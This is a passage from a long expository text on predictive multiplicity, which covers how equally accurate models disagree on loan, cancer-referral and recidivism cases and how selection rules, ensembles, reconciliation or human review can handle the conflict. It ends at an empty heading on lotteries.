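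In the breast cancer data, ambiguity is about ten times discrepancy because ambiguity can use a different competing model for each patient, while discrepancy uses the same one for all patients. Shifting one patient's predicted risk by 20 points hardly affects average performance, so there is often a competing model that does it. Shifting many patients' risks at once usually lowers performance too much. If no competing model makes such a shift for more than 3.6% of patients, it takes at least ten models to cover the 35.3% whose risk can shift that much. For sleep apnoea, it takes at least 80.

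A hospital that replaces its breast cancer model can thus expect few large changes in its patients' risk estimates. But more than a third of patients have an estimate that depends on the choice of model, and they could object on that ground. Discrepancy is more useful for planning a switch, and ambiguity for counting the people who could object.

Models are more likely to conflict on borderline cases and on unusual ones. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that, for every patient in the breast cancer data with a baseline risk between 45% and 55%, some model with an AUC at most 0.005 lower could have given an estimate at least 20 points different. Across their datasets, fewer than 10% of the cases with more than 20 exact duplicates were ambiguous. Common cases are less prone to conflict because a model that changes its prediction for one of them changes it for all the identical cases too,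 which usually makes the model less accurate. In their tests on artificial data, unusual cases were prone to conflict mainly when they were also near the boundary between the two predictions.

### Conflict in subgroups

An average can hide large differences between groups. When Marx and colleagues predicted rearrest for violent crime, competing models could reverse the predictions for 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of white people. In the rearrest data of Watson-Daniels and colleagues, ambiguity was 39% for African-Americans, 49% for white people and 98% for Hispanic people.

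Small groups are at particular risk of conflicting predictions because they contribute little to overall performance. If a group makes up 5% of the cases, a model's error rate in that group can rise by 20 percentage points while its overall accuracy falls by only one point. A tolerance of one point therefore allows models to disagree about many of the group's members. Watson-Daniels and colleagues showed this with artificial data in which a majority and a minority followed different patterns. When the majority was ten times larger, ambiguity was much higher in the minority.

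Group size can't be the whole explanation, though, because African-Americans had more conflict than white people in one study and less in the other. The two studies used different outcomes and different definitions of conflict. A lender can't tell from published results which of its groups will have the most disputed cases, so it has to measure this itself. It should also report how many people are in each group, because in a group of 40, one disputed case adds 2.5 percentage points to the group's conflict rate.

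### Less conflict than the worst case

Equally accurate models can agree on most cases. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess inmates' risk of reoffending. They built 78 possible replacements, all simple scoring systems with whole-number weights and a tolerance of one percentage point, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. On average, two of the models gave the same prediction for 91% of the people. All 78 agreed on nearly 70% of them.

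Singh and Castillo also worked out how low the average agreement could have been. If *r* out of *K* models are wrong about a person, then *r* × (*K* − *r*) pairs of models disagree about that person. For the loan applicant with 14 votes against 6, that is 84 of the 190 possible pairs. For a given average error rate, disagreement is greatest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible over the people. This gives

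average agreement ≥ 1 − [*m*(*K* − *m*) − *f*(1 − *f*)] / [*K*(*K* − 1)/2],

where *m* is the average number of models that are wrong about a person and *f* is the fractional part of *m*. For 78 models that are each wrong 35% of the time, which is about the error rate of scoring systems like these on the test data, the lower limit is 54%. The observed 91% is far above it because the models mostly made the same errors.

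Most of the disagreement was about people close to the decision threshold. If all the disputed cases had been equally disputed, about 14 of the 78 models would have been in the minority on each, a conflict ratio of 0.18. The models agreed this much even though they weighted the same features quite differently.

Singh and Castillo suggest that their requirements for the models may have helped reduce conflict. An inmate's progress in rehabilitation could never raise the predicted risk, and each model had to have similar error rates across groups defined by age, sex and nationality. Such requirements exclude some models that would otherwise count as competitors. They can be worth having for their own sake, so a lender or hospital with similar requirements might also reduce conflict.

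The study is good evidence that the worst case can be a poor guide to practice, but about 30% of people still had a disputed prediction, three times the share that Marx and colleagues found with their pool of 1,100 similar models. The real share may be higher, because all 78 models learned from the same training data and the search covered only one kind of model. Singh and Castillo note that a pool can't show whether some acceptable model would reverse a particular person's prediction. Finding out would take a separate search for each person, as in constrained retraining.

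### Choices that inflate or hide conflict

Models should count as conflicting on a case when they would lead to different decisions. Watson-Daniels and colleagues give an artificial example of two models that agree on every yes-or-no prediction, although one puts a certain case's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40%. At the hospital's 10% threshold for referral to a cancer surgeon, only the second estimate would lead to a referral. The woman with estimates of 7% and 13% wouldn't count as a conflict if the definition required a 20-point difference, yet her referral depends on which model is used. The 35.3% figure for breast cancer therefore doesn't measure the share of patients whose treatment would change. To find that share, a hospital should count the patients whose viable prediction range crosses its decision threshold.

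The performance metric affects which models are in the set. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that ambiguity and discrepancy varied considerably depending on whether they defined the set by loss, AUC or calibration. The viable prediction ranges were widest for sleep apnoea when they used loss, and for breast cancer when they used AUC. Loss is often the easiest metric to compute with, but models with nearly the same loss can have quite different AUCs. A hospital that chooses its models by AUC should also use AUC to define the set, or it may count conflicts with models it would never have accepted.

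Too wide a tolerance has a similar effect. In their main test on the employment data, Frohnapfel and colleagues allowed a loss of ten percentage points of accuracy. Their best tree was right about 78% of the time, so trees that were right only 68% of the time also qualified. Always guessing the more common answer would have been right 53% of the time. They found the same pattern with other kinds of model at a tolerance of two points. A ten-point tolerance is acceptable for comparing search methods, but it would be a poor basis for telling a rejected applicant that an equally good model would have accepted her.

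The amount of conflict found also depends on which kinds of model are considered. If any rule counts as a model, including the kind mentioned earlier that changes a single decision, ambiguity is always 100% once the tolerance allows one more error. If only one kind of model counts, much of the conflict may stay hidden. For example, all of a lender's linear models might accept an applicant whom all of its decision trees reject, and a search within either kind would find no conflict over that applicant. The comparison of two intensive-care models described earlier suggests that the choice of features can matter just as much. A sensible set would include every kind of model and every selection of features that the developers seriously considered.

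### When all the models agree

A conflict ratio of zero may only mean that the search covered too few models. If 5% of the good models that ordinary training might produce would reverse a decision, a pool of 20 good models would still be unanimous 36% of the time, and a pool of 100 less than 1% of the time. Frohnapfel and colleagues therefore treat a ratio above zero as proof of conflict but are more cautious about a ratio of zero.

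Even if every possible competing model agreed, they could all be wrong, because models that learn from the same records share the gaps and mistakes in those records. In the earlier example, two models made ten errors each and shared five of them, so reviewing only the disputed cases would have missed half of each model's errors.

Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, measure how many errors escape in this way and propose a score for deciding which cases a person should review. It combines the predictions of several competing models:

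consistency score = |average prediction − ½| − average change when the inputs change slightly.

Suppose five models give an applicant an average default risk of 0.8, which is 0.3 away from 0.5. If small changes to her recorded income and debts move the models' predictions by 0.1 on average, her score is 0.3 minus 0.1, or 0.2. Cases that score below a chosen level go to a person. Subtracting the average movement lowers the score of cases on which the models agree but might easily have given different answers.

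One of their tests used language models that judged whether two sentences meant the same thing. The models differed only in their random seeds, and their error rates were within three percentage points of the best model's. With a single model, about 40% of the wrong predictions were not sent for review. This fell to about 25% with three models and about 15% with the full pool of 100. Ten models were enough for most of the improvement, though larger groups also sent more correct predictions to review. The score from five or ten models also tracked disagreement in the full pool better than the score from one model.

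These results suggest that an organisation can get much of the benefit of a large pool from about ten models. But Banerjee and colleagues measure the distance from a threshold of 50%. A lender with a 5% limit would have to measure it from 5% and test how well that works. The 15% of errors that went undetected even with 100 models also show that agreement among models, however many there are, doesn't prove a prediction right. To catch mistakes that all its models share, a lender needs information that none of them used, such as a new check of the applicant's records or, later, whether she repaid.

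## Choosing one model for stated reasons

A lender that has found several equally good models still has to decide which one to use. Black and colleagues propose that it choose by a selection rule, in four steps:

1. Before comparing models, write down the properties that any acceptable model must have.
2. Give a reason for each property.
3. Discard every model that lacks one of them, however accurate it is.
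4. Keep a record of the rule, the reasons and the search for models.

Their example for loans requires a model to be more than 95% accurate, to use only features from the applicant's recent banking activity, and to have nearly equal true positive rates across demographic groups. (If "positive" means repayment, the true positive rate is the model's acceptance rate among applicants who would repay.) The record should also state how much money, staff and data the developers had, so that a rejected applicant or a regulator can judge whether they searched hard enough. The extra work need not be large, because developers already train many models when they tune the settings. They normally keep only the most accurate one, but under the rule they would keep every model that meets the requirements.

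A rule of this form can still justify very little. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, a 2025 paper on making models agree, mentions equitable true positive rates as a possible requirement, but the rule in its experiments requires only an average accuracy between 0.65 and 0.70. That is enough for testing an algorithm, but a rejected applicant would learn from it only that the lender's model was about as accurate as the others.

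### What speaks for and against each criterion

Errors in a predicted risk matter most near the decision threshold, where they can change the decision. A hospital that refers women at a predicted risk of 10% can therefore require good calibration among past patients with predicted risks between, say, 5% and 15%. But there may be few such patients. If the hospital allows a gap of three percentage points between predicted and observed rates, even a perfectly calibrated model would fail about a third of the time with 100 patients and about one time in twenty with 400.

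The consequences of each kind of error are harder to leave out, because models with similar accuracy can make very different errors. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, compared two programs that build models automatically, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 datasets. AutoGluon's best model was more accurate on 24 of them, but H2O's best model found a larger share of the positive cases on 25. In the Catalan prison study, the RisCanvi model in use correctly classified 71.5% of the people released in 2019, while the simple scoring systems that Singh and Castillo first built correctly classified 64.6%. But RisCanvi missed 84% of those who reoffended, and the scoring systems missed 17%. The scoring systems also wrongly flagged 43% of those who did not reoffend, compared with 5% for RisCanvi. Nobody can say which is better without deciding how serious each kind of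 error is. An organisation may be tempted to count only the consequences for itself, but Singh and Castillo point out that the inmate suffers when a model overestimates their risk.

Stability under retraining is easy to defend to a patient, who might reasonably object if a slightly different sample of past patients would have changed her referral. Developers can measure it by rebuilding each model on resampled data and counting the decisions that change. It can't be the only criterion, since a model that gives every woman the same 49% risk is perfectly stable. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) warns that averaging models trained on parts of the data, one way to gain stability, may reduce accuracy so much that the gain becomes meaningless. A model also isn't necessarily stable just because the developers' procedure always picks it from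 the same data. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) notes that the data are a chance sample, so a fixed procedure may hide disagreement without resolving it.

A rule can also limit the differences in error rates between groups. Developers usually have to search for models that meet such a limit, and in US lending the law may press them to do so. Singh and Castillo cite evidence that a model drawn at random from the competing set may discriminate much more than the fairest one, and *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) offers techniques for finding the fairest. But differences between groups are hard to measure reliably. Singh and Castillo compared their scoring systems with CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. On the training data, the largest difference between groups in the rate of wrongly flagged people was 30 percentage points for the scoring systems and 18 for CatBoost.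 On the people released in 2019, the differences were 2.5 and 11 points. A prison service that had judged fairness by this measure on the training data would have picked CatBoost, which later did worse.

Lenders can also prefer models that rely on features people can change, such as debts, over models that rely on age, so that a rejected applicant has something she can do. Black and colleagues point out that a model that makes improvement easier for most applicants may make it harder for one of them, who can ask why the lender didn't choose the model that suited her. The changes an applicant makes should also improve her real chance of repaying. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, describe the aim as changing both the decision and the true outcome, so that she gets the loan and repays it. Paying off a debt may do both,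 but a cosmetic change to her bank records would change only the decision. Preferring changeable features seems out of place for the woman with the ovarian tumour, because her age helps predict her risk even though she can't change it.

### Simple models among the equals

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, argue that a simple model can usually match the accuracy of a complex one on noisy data in tables, so developers can ask for a model that people can read and check without giving up accuracy. Their main example is a set of credit histories that the scoring company FICO released for a competition on explaining opaque models. The organisers thought that no model of these data could be both interpretable and accurate. In tests, an eight-layer neural network was right 72.2% of the time and boosted trees 72.3%. An interpretable model that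 adds up scores for groups of features reached 73.8%, and a single decision tree with seven leaves reached about 72%. These differences mean little because there was a spread of about two points between test samples.

They explain this partly by noise. Whether someone repays a loan depends on events that an application form can't record, such as losing a job the next year. A complex model can easily learn chance patterns in the training sample and then do worse on new cases. Developers who notice this switch to simpler models, and a larger share of simpler models come close to the best performance. A second argument assumes that every complex model has a simple one near it that makes almost the same predictions. If the set of good complex models is large and varied enough, some of those simple models must fall inside it.

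The prison study supports them, since the scoring systems did about as well as CatBoost on the people released in 2019. But the argument has limits, several of which Rudin and colleagues state. It doesn't cover outcomes determined, without noise, by a complicated function of the inputs, and they allow exceptions for some uses of medical images. Good simple models are also hard to find. Older tree-building methods rarely produce one that is accurate enough, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, found that methods designed to keep models small took significantly longer to train.

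Newer opaque models may also have become more accurate than simple ones. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) reports a broad benchmark in which TabPFN-2.5, a pretrained model for data in tables, substantially outperformed tuned tree-based models. Where the difference is large, a simple model may no longer be within the tolerance. Some interpretability may be recoverable. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) changed the last layer of such models so that every prediction is a weighted average of past outcomes. The changed models performed about as well as existing ones on 55 datasets. A lender could then see which past borrowers counted towards a prediction, though not necessarily why the network treated them as similar to the applicant.

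In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025) show that small models tend to be stable and to reveal little about the people in the training data, but that deliberate changes to their inputs can easily cause errors. They prove that for some short lists of if-then rules, changing a single yes-or-no feature in each case is enough to cause many errors. Simple models can also disagree with one another, as the small trees for the COMPAS data did.

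A sensible practice is to measure the best complex model's performance and then try to match it with a simple model. This is close to what Rudin and colleagues recommend. If the simple model falls short by more than the tolerance, the developers have a reason to use the complex one and can record the size of the gap.

### Five models and three criteria

Suppose the hospital with the 10% threshold has five models of ovarian malignancy. It compares them on 2,000 past patients, of whom 600 had cancer. Each model leads to 300 wrong decisions about referral, so all five are 85% accurate. Before the comparison, the hospital wrote down three criteria:

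- The model misses at most 30 of the 600 cancers, because a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary referral.
- Among the 400 or so women to whom the model gives a risk between 5% and 15%, the observed cancer rate is within three points of the average prediction (10% for all five models).
- When developers rebuild the model on resampled data, on average no more than 5% of women get a different decision.

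| Model | Missed cancers | Unnecessary referrals | Cancer rate near the threshold | Decisions changed by retraining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 276 | 11% | 3% | Passes |
| B | 60 | 240 | 11% | 4% | Fails on missed cancers |
| C | 26 | 274 | 5% | 3% | Fails on calibration |
| D | 22 | 278 | 9% | 9% | Fails on stability |
| E | 28 | 272 | 12% | 4% | Passes |

The 10% threshold implies that one missed cancer is as bad as nine unnecessary referrals. With that weighting, model B's errors are as bad as 780 unnecessary referrals and model A's as bad as 492, although the two models are equally accurate. Models A and E remain as candidates. They disagree on 80 of the 2,000 women, and each is correct for 40 of those.

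The record includes the date of the rule, the reason for each limit, how the developers built the five models and why they stopped at five. It also includes the results of the rejected models. Model D missed fewer cancers than either model that passed, so the hospital has to explain why it gave up that advantage for stability. The record also shows that two models passed, how often they disagree and how the hospital chose one.

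An organisation benefits from keeping the surviving models as well as their scores. Hsu and colleagues point out that if it discovers a flaw in the model it uses, it can then switch to another good one without retraining. They also show that disclosing many models reveals more about the training data than disclosing one, so a hospital might let an auditor examine the models without publishing them all.

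### How a selection rule can fail

The hospital's reasons would be worth much less if it had thought of them after seeing the table, because it could have found a criterion that favored almost any of the five models. Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *X-Hacking*, show how easily an automated search can find an accurate model whose explanation supports a desired conclusion. They also warn that choices made after seeing the data are open to this problem even if nobody means to mislead. The rule also has to specify the method of measurement. In *One Model Many Scores* (2023), changing only the evaluation method could move the fairness scores of 94.5% of the models by at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

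Fixing everything in advance conflicts with another proposal by Rudin and colleagues, who want experts to browse the whole set of good models and pick one that fits their knowledge, even if nobody wrote that knowledge down beforehand. Their proposal is reasonable because people often recognise a flaw only when they see it. A doctor might notice that a model lowers a patient's predicted risk because of a finding that textbooks treat as a warning sign. The hospital could then add a requirement to the rule, record the date and the reason, apply the requirement to all the models, and test those that pass on patients whose data nobody has used yet.

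Fresh data are also the remedy when developers choose among many models using one test set. Suppose they test 100 models, each with a true accuracy of 85%, on the same 1,000 cases. If the models' errors were unrelated, the top score would be about 88%. Shared errors make the spread smaller, but the top score is still likely to be too high. Selecting on other criteria has the same problem. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes searching for a favourable result on one fairness measure as a multiple comparisons problem, in which enough attempts will eventually produce a good result by luck.

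A developer acting in bad faith could follow the rule and still discriminate. Black and colleagues warn that models can reach the same predictions for different reasons, so a lender that wanted to keep rejecting one group could look for a model that does so using only features that seem harmless. A criterion that only bans certain features wouldn't prevent this. Even well-meant bans may not work. People who propose removing non-violent arrests from criminal risk scores seem to expect smaller racial disparities, but that result isn't guaranteed. Black and colleagues therefore recommend stating the desired outcome directly, such as a limit on the difference between groups.

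The most common problem is probably that more than one model passes, as models A and E do in the example. They disagree about only 16 of the women with cancer, of whom A catches ten and E six. If the two models were equally good, chance would give one of them a lead at least this large about 45% of the time. That lead is therefore a weak reason for the hospital to lower its limit on missed cancers to 25, which would leave only A.

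Woźnica and colleagues propose keeping the models that are near the best on two measures and choosing the one with the highest weighted total. The weights need a justification, but two of their three methods calculate them from how the scores are distributed among the models, which doesn't reflect how much a missed cancer matters to a patient. A difference due to chance can still decide which model has the highest total.

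### Whether a reason for the model is a reason for the decision

Suppose the hospital adopts model A, which gives the woman with the ovarian tumour a risk of 7%. Model E gives her 13%. The hospital has good reasons for using A, but it is less clear that those reasons justify not referring her.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* suggests that people should justify and evaluate policies rather than single actions, because judging a decision by its outcome ignores what anyone could have known at the time. On this view, if the hospital can defend its policy of following model A, it has also defended its decision about the patient. The paper is more cautious about rare and grave decisions, such as the choice of treatment for breast cancer. A model that is well calibrated over many cases may not be over a handful, although a good record still gives some reason to trust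 its next prediction.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue the opposite, that conflicting predictions from models with equal empirical and theoretical support can be grounds for reversing a decision by the decision maker's own standards. The hospital's standard is to refer every woman whose risk, given her recorded features, is at least 10%. If A and E are equally well supported, the hospital doesn't know whether she meets that standard. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* raises the related concern that patients can't give meaningful consent if the rationale for a decision varies unpredictably between equally valid models.

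Much depends on whether the evidence supports the models equally, and some selection criteria bear on this more than others. If model E had been badly calibrated near 10%, the hospital would have had some reason to believe that her risk was closer to 7% than to 13%. If it had rejected E only for being hard to read, it would have had a good reason to use A but no evidence that her risk was closer to 7%. In the example, E passed every test that A passed, so the second answer seems right in her case.

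The first answer allows for this, because a policy doesn't have to follow one model in every case. The hospital could follow model A except where E disagrees, and have a doctor look again at those women, who made up 4% of the past patients. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) goes further and argues for combining many models and withholding uncertain predictions rather than searching for a single best model.

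## Combining models, passing cases to people, or drawing lots

The hospital whose models A and E both passed its selection rule can run both on every woman, along with a hundred other models, provided it has a rule for cases where they disagree. Any such rule disadvantages someone, whether the patient or applicant, the organisation, or the people who would otherwise have had the place.

### Averaging and voting

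An ensemble combines several models into one prediction, usually by averaging their risk estimates or letting them vote. Both methods reduce the influence of chance in training. Suppose 60% of the models a lender might reasonably have trained would accept an applicant. One model picked at random would reject her 40% of the time. A majority vote of 21 randomly picked models would reject her about 17% of the time, and a vote of 101 about 2%.

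Two ensembles can still disagree. If only 51% of the possible models would accept the applicant, a majority vote of 101 of them rejects her about 42% of the time. A lender that trained a second set of 101 models would reach the opposite decision about her nearly half the time. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) point out in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* that for an ensemble of any fixed size, the vote on some cases is so close that replacing a few models reverses it. An ensemble also reduces only the disagreement caused by what its developers varied. If its hundred networks differ only in their random seeds, they all share the same features and past cases, and networks built on other features might mostly vote the other way.

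Averaging and voting can lead to different decisions too. If four models put an applicant's risk at 4% and a fifth puts it at 14%, the average is 6%. A lender with a 5% limit would reject her by the average but accept her by a vote of four to one. The average makes sense if the lender thinks each model is equally likely to be right, because the lender's expected loss depends on how large the risk is. But one faulty model can sway an average more easily than a vote. Since there are reasons for either method, the lender should choose one before it sees any applicants.

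Ensembles take more computing, and they may not be noticeably more accurate. In Black, Leino and Fredrikson's tests on credit default records from Taiwan, single networks were right 82.0% of the time and ensembles 82.2%. Ensembles also disadvantage people whom only a minority of good models would accept. An applicant whom 40% of the possible models would accept has a 40% chance of a loan if the lender picks one model at random, but only a 2% chance if it uses a majority vote of 101 models. If several lenders take votes over similar pools of models, nearly all of the lenders will turn her down.

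### Answering only when the vote is clear

Black, Leino and Fredrikson propose a selective ensemble, which abstains when the vote is too close. It works as follows:

1. Train *n* models, making the random choices afresh for each.
2. For a new case, count the votes for the two most common answers.
3. Calculate how often fair coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction.
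4. If the result is 5% or less, give the majority's answer. Otherwise abstain.

The earlier loan applicant had 14 votes for repayment and 6 for default. Twenty coin tosses can fall in 1,048,576 ways, and 60,460 of them have 14 or more heads, so

*p* = 2 × 60,460 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.115.

This is above 5%, so the ensemble abstains. With 15 votes against 5, the number of ways falls to 21,700 and *p* falls to about 0.041, so the ensemble predicts repayment.

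The test guarantees that, for any case, there is at most a 5% chance that the ensemble gives an answer other than the one most models from the same training process would give. The results were better than this in experiments on seven datasets, mostly from credit and medicine, where no two selective ensembles of ten or more networks ever gave opposite answers. By comparison, among 24 single networks that differed only in their random seeds, at least two disagreed on 57% of the cases in a small German credit dataset and on 8% of those in the Taiwanese one.

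With 20 networks, the selective ensembles abstained on 16.5% of cases in the German data and 2.3% in the Taiwanese data. This gave up little accuracy. On the German data, the ordinary vote was right on 74.7% of all cases and the selective ensemble on 66.4%. The 8.3-point difference means that the ordinary vote was right on only about half of the cases on which the selective ensemble abstained.

The size of the pool affects how clear the vote has to be.

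| Models in the pool | Narrowest vote that gets an answer at the 5% level | Conflict ratio of that vote |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | – |
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 61 to 39 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 532 to 468 | 0.47 |

A pool of five models always abstains, because even a unanimous vote has a *p* of 0.0625. A pool of 1,000 gives an answer even when 468 of its models disagree with the majority. With enough models, the test can identify the majority answer for almost anyone, but it doesn't show that the minority is small. A rejected applicant is likely to care about the size of the minority, so a lender should also abstain whenever the conflict ratio exceeds a fixed level, such as 0.2, however many models it has.

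Abstention takes staff time and delays the decision for the person concerned. For a lender with 20,000 applications a year, an abstention rate of 2.3% means 460 reviews, and a rate of 16.5% means 3,300. Models tend to disagree about unusual cases, and sometimes about small groups, so the same kinds of people may face most of these delays.

### Correcting models until they agree

Unlike voting, reconciliation, the repeated counting test described earlier, changes the models. Developers run Roth and colleagues' algorithm for it, Reconcile, on past cases that neither model was trained on. They choose a tolerance ε for differences between predictions and a share α of cases on which larger differences are acceptable.

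In each round, the algorithm can correct model A or model B, either in the group where A predicts the higher risk or in the group where B does. For each of these four options, it squares the gap between the group's observed rate and the model's average prediction for that group, then multiplies the square by the group's share of all cases. It picks the option with the largest product and shifts that model's predictions for that group by the gap.

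Suppose a lender has 10,000 fresh loans and sets both ε and α at 5%. Its models differ by more than five points on 1,000 of the loans.

| Group | Loans | A's average | B's average | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gives the higher risk | 600 | 14% | 6% | 7% |
| B gives the higher risk | 400 | 5% | 12% | 10% |

Model A's error on the 600 loans gives the largest result, 0.06 × 0.07² = 0.000294. So the algorithm lowers A's predictions for those loans by seven points, and A's average squared error falls by exactly 0.000294. If the models now roughly agree on nearly all of the 600, the algorithm stops, even though they still differ on the other 400, because those are only 4% of the loans.

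The corrected model is the old one plus a list of adjustments, so it may no longer be a linear model or a small tree. Roth and colleagues think the freedom to change the kind of model is essential, because they trace predictive multiplicity to keeping to one kind. A lender that chose a simple model so that people could read it would find the corrected version harder to read.

*Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* reports 4,517 runs of the algorithm on pairs of models with similar error, using five public datasets. The algorithm always finished within seven rounds, although the theoretical limits ranged from 344 to 5,256. The models' errors generally fell, and the final disagreement was zero in nearly every run.

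But ε was 20 percentage points in these experiments, so zero disagreement meant only that no two predictions differed by more than that. The algorithm would therefore leave the applicant's estimates of 4% and 6% unchanged. To reconcile them, the lender would have to set ε below two points. The data required grow roughly with 1/ε², so lowering ε from 20 points to two would take about 100 times as many past cases.

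Developers with more than two models can reconcile them one after another. In the same experiments, replacing two or three models with random guessers was enough to spoil a majority vote, but sequential reconciliation kept working until no real models were left. After reconciliation, a model that had guessed at random for a minority group was almost as accurate for that group as the sound model it was paired with. But ordinary averaging did better on the one dataset where the models predicted a quantity rather than a yes-or-no outcome.

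The order in which developers reconcile the models affects the result. On one set of income data, the final squared error was 0.155 in one order and 0.146 in another. Reconciliation can bring back the problem it was meant to solve, since a rejected applicant can ask why the lender used this order. The lender could try several orders and keep the one with the lowest error on new data, but some orders will probably tie.

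### Nearly equal predictions and opposite decisions

Du, Ngo and Wu (2025), in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making*, show that two models can approximately agree about almost everyone and still lead a decision-maker to actions with substantially higher losses. Suppose a lender has a single risk limit of 5%, its models never differ by more than 0.4 percentage points, and a tenth of its applicants have risks between 4.8% and 5.2%. The models could then lead to opposite decisions about all of those applicants. The lender's own loss would usually be small, because a loan near the limit roughly breaks even, but the choice of model could determine whether an applicant gets the loan. Du and colleagues extend reconciliation so that the models also come to agree on the best action for nearly everyone.

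Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, propose three methods for larger pools. They tested the methods on the 25 best models for each of four prediction tasks: income, reoffending, moving house and long commutes.

Their main method, pairwise reconciliation, starts with the models that disagree most. It corrects whichever model does worse on the disputed cases, and keeps the correction only if that model's error falls. Predictions more than five points apart became 91% to almost 100% less common, while accuracy changed by −0.7% to +2.6% relative to simple averaging. Each correction moves the model partly towards the observed outcomes and partly towards the pool's original average. Some of the agreement therefore comes from pulling the models together, which adds no evidence about a rejected applicant's risk.

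A second method, local patching, uses the past cases most similar to a new one. If a model's predictions for those cases were mostly too high or mostly too low, the method shifts its prediction for the new case to compensate. This can correct a mistake that all the models share, which reconciliation can't detect. Used alone, local patching reduced accuracy on all four tasks, by up to 4.2%. Haghighat and colleagues suspect that the five similar cases they used for each prediction were too few.

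The third method, outlier correction, is harder to defend for a lender. It finds past cases whose outcomes contradict the models' average prediction, reverses the recorded outcomes and retrains the models. Reversing an outcome makes sense if the record is wrong. But a lender with a 5% limit lends only to people with low predicted risks, so nearly all of its defaults contradict the models. If the lender treated a default as an outlier whenever the average prediction was below 10%, it would relabel most of its defaults as repaid loans and then underestimate the risk of new ones.

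When reconciliation works by finding real errors, it gives a better justification than a vote does. The lender can tell the applicant that the model that favoured her was measurably wrong about people like her and has been corrected. The main drawbacks are that reconciliation needs fresh data and that the lender has to maintain the corrected models. Some applicants also lose a favourable prediction, though they have little reason to complain if the evidence shows it was mistaken.

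### Passing disputed cases to people

Some cases will remain in dispute after any of these procedures. Roth and colleagues imagine a man named Kasey who is among the 1% of people about whom two reconciled models still disagree. The models' agreement about everyone else is no comfort to him. But because few people are in his position, an organisation can afford to spend more on each, for example by sending their cases to a panel of experts.

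The admissions experiment mentioned earlier, in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested whether admissions officers simply follow the score they are shown. It covered 19,545 applications to a selective US university. Two models scored each applicant's chance of admission from 1 to 10. They used the same features and method, but one was trained on a single year of past applications and the other on two. They performed similarly overall but gave different scores to 73.2% of the applicants. The officers saw one of the two scores, drawn at random, and didn't know which model it came from.

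Among applicants with two different scores, the university admitted about 4.0% of those whose lower score was shown to officers and 4.4% of those whose higher score was shown. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.21) and didn't grow steadily as the scores moved further apart, so the choice of score seems not to have swayed the officers' decisions.

This is encouraging, but the standard error of 0.33 points leaves a range of roughly −0.2 to +1.1 points. Only about 4% of applicants were admitted, so an effect at the top of that range would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The experiment therefore rules out a large dependence on the choice of model, but the dependence could still be big enough to matter to an applicant.

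The officers were also unusually well placed to ignore the score. They had essays and recommendation letters that the models never saw, and the university used the scores to direct attention, with no cut-off. A loan officer who sees only the application form and a risk estimate has much less information. Other field studies reviewed in the same paper had mixed results. Judges in Virginia gave longer sentences when risk scores were higher, but were lenient with young defendants despite high scores. Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reduced a racial gap to 9%, from the 20% that the algorithm alone would have produced. In Kentucky, judges overrode a recommended default to set harsher bail conditions more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

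People can also disagree with one another, so the outcome of a disputed case may depend on which officer reviews it instead of on which model the lender picked. An organisation can measure this disagreement by having two reviewers assess a sample of cases separately. It would also be sensible to give reviewers information that the models lacked, and to tell them that the models disagree rather than show them one score. The organisation has to pay for the reviewers' time, and the person affected waits longer and may get a worse decision if the reviewers are biased.

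### Giving everyone their most favourable prediction

Roth and colleagues suggest another answer for people like Kasey, which is to use whichever prediction favours them. Singh and Castillo tested a similar rule for prison inmates, which used the lowest risk that any model assigned. Under such a rule, the applicant with estimates of 4% and 6% gets her loan, and no rejected applicant can complain that an equally good model would have accepted them.

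The lender pays for the extra defaults. Its 5% limit implies that one default costs as much as 19 good loans earn. Suppose the rule adds 40 disputed applicants. If two default, the profit on the other 38 loans exactly covers the losses. If three default, the losses equal the profit on 57 good loans, but only 37 loans are repaid, so the lender has a net loss equal to the profit on 20 good loans. It may pass that cost on to other borrowers through higher interest rates. The applicants who default are also harmed, because they are left with debts and a damaged credit record.

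The cost rises with the number of models, because each new model can add people whom no other model would accept. With enough models, almost everybody would qualify. Roth and colleagues offer the rule only for the few cases left after reconciliation, and it seems reasonable there. Without reconciliation, the lender would have an incentive to keep its pool of models small so that it found few disputes, so the search for competing models would need its own written standard.

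The rule also depends on everyone knowing which prediction is favourable. An estimate of 7% spares the woman with the ovarian tumour a visit to a cancer surgeon but may leave a cancer untreated. A cautious hospital would refer her if any good model put her risk at 10% or more, but this policy would also lead to unnecessary referrals for other patients. When places are limited, the rule can't work, as explained earlier.

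### Lotteries for scarce places

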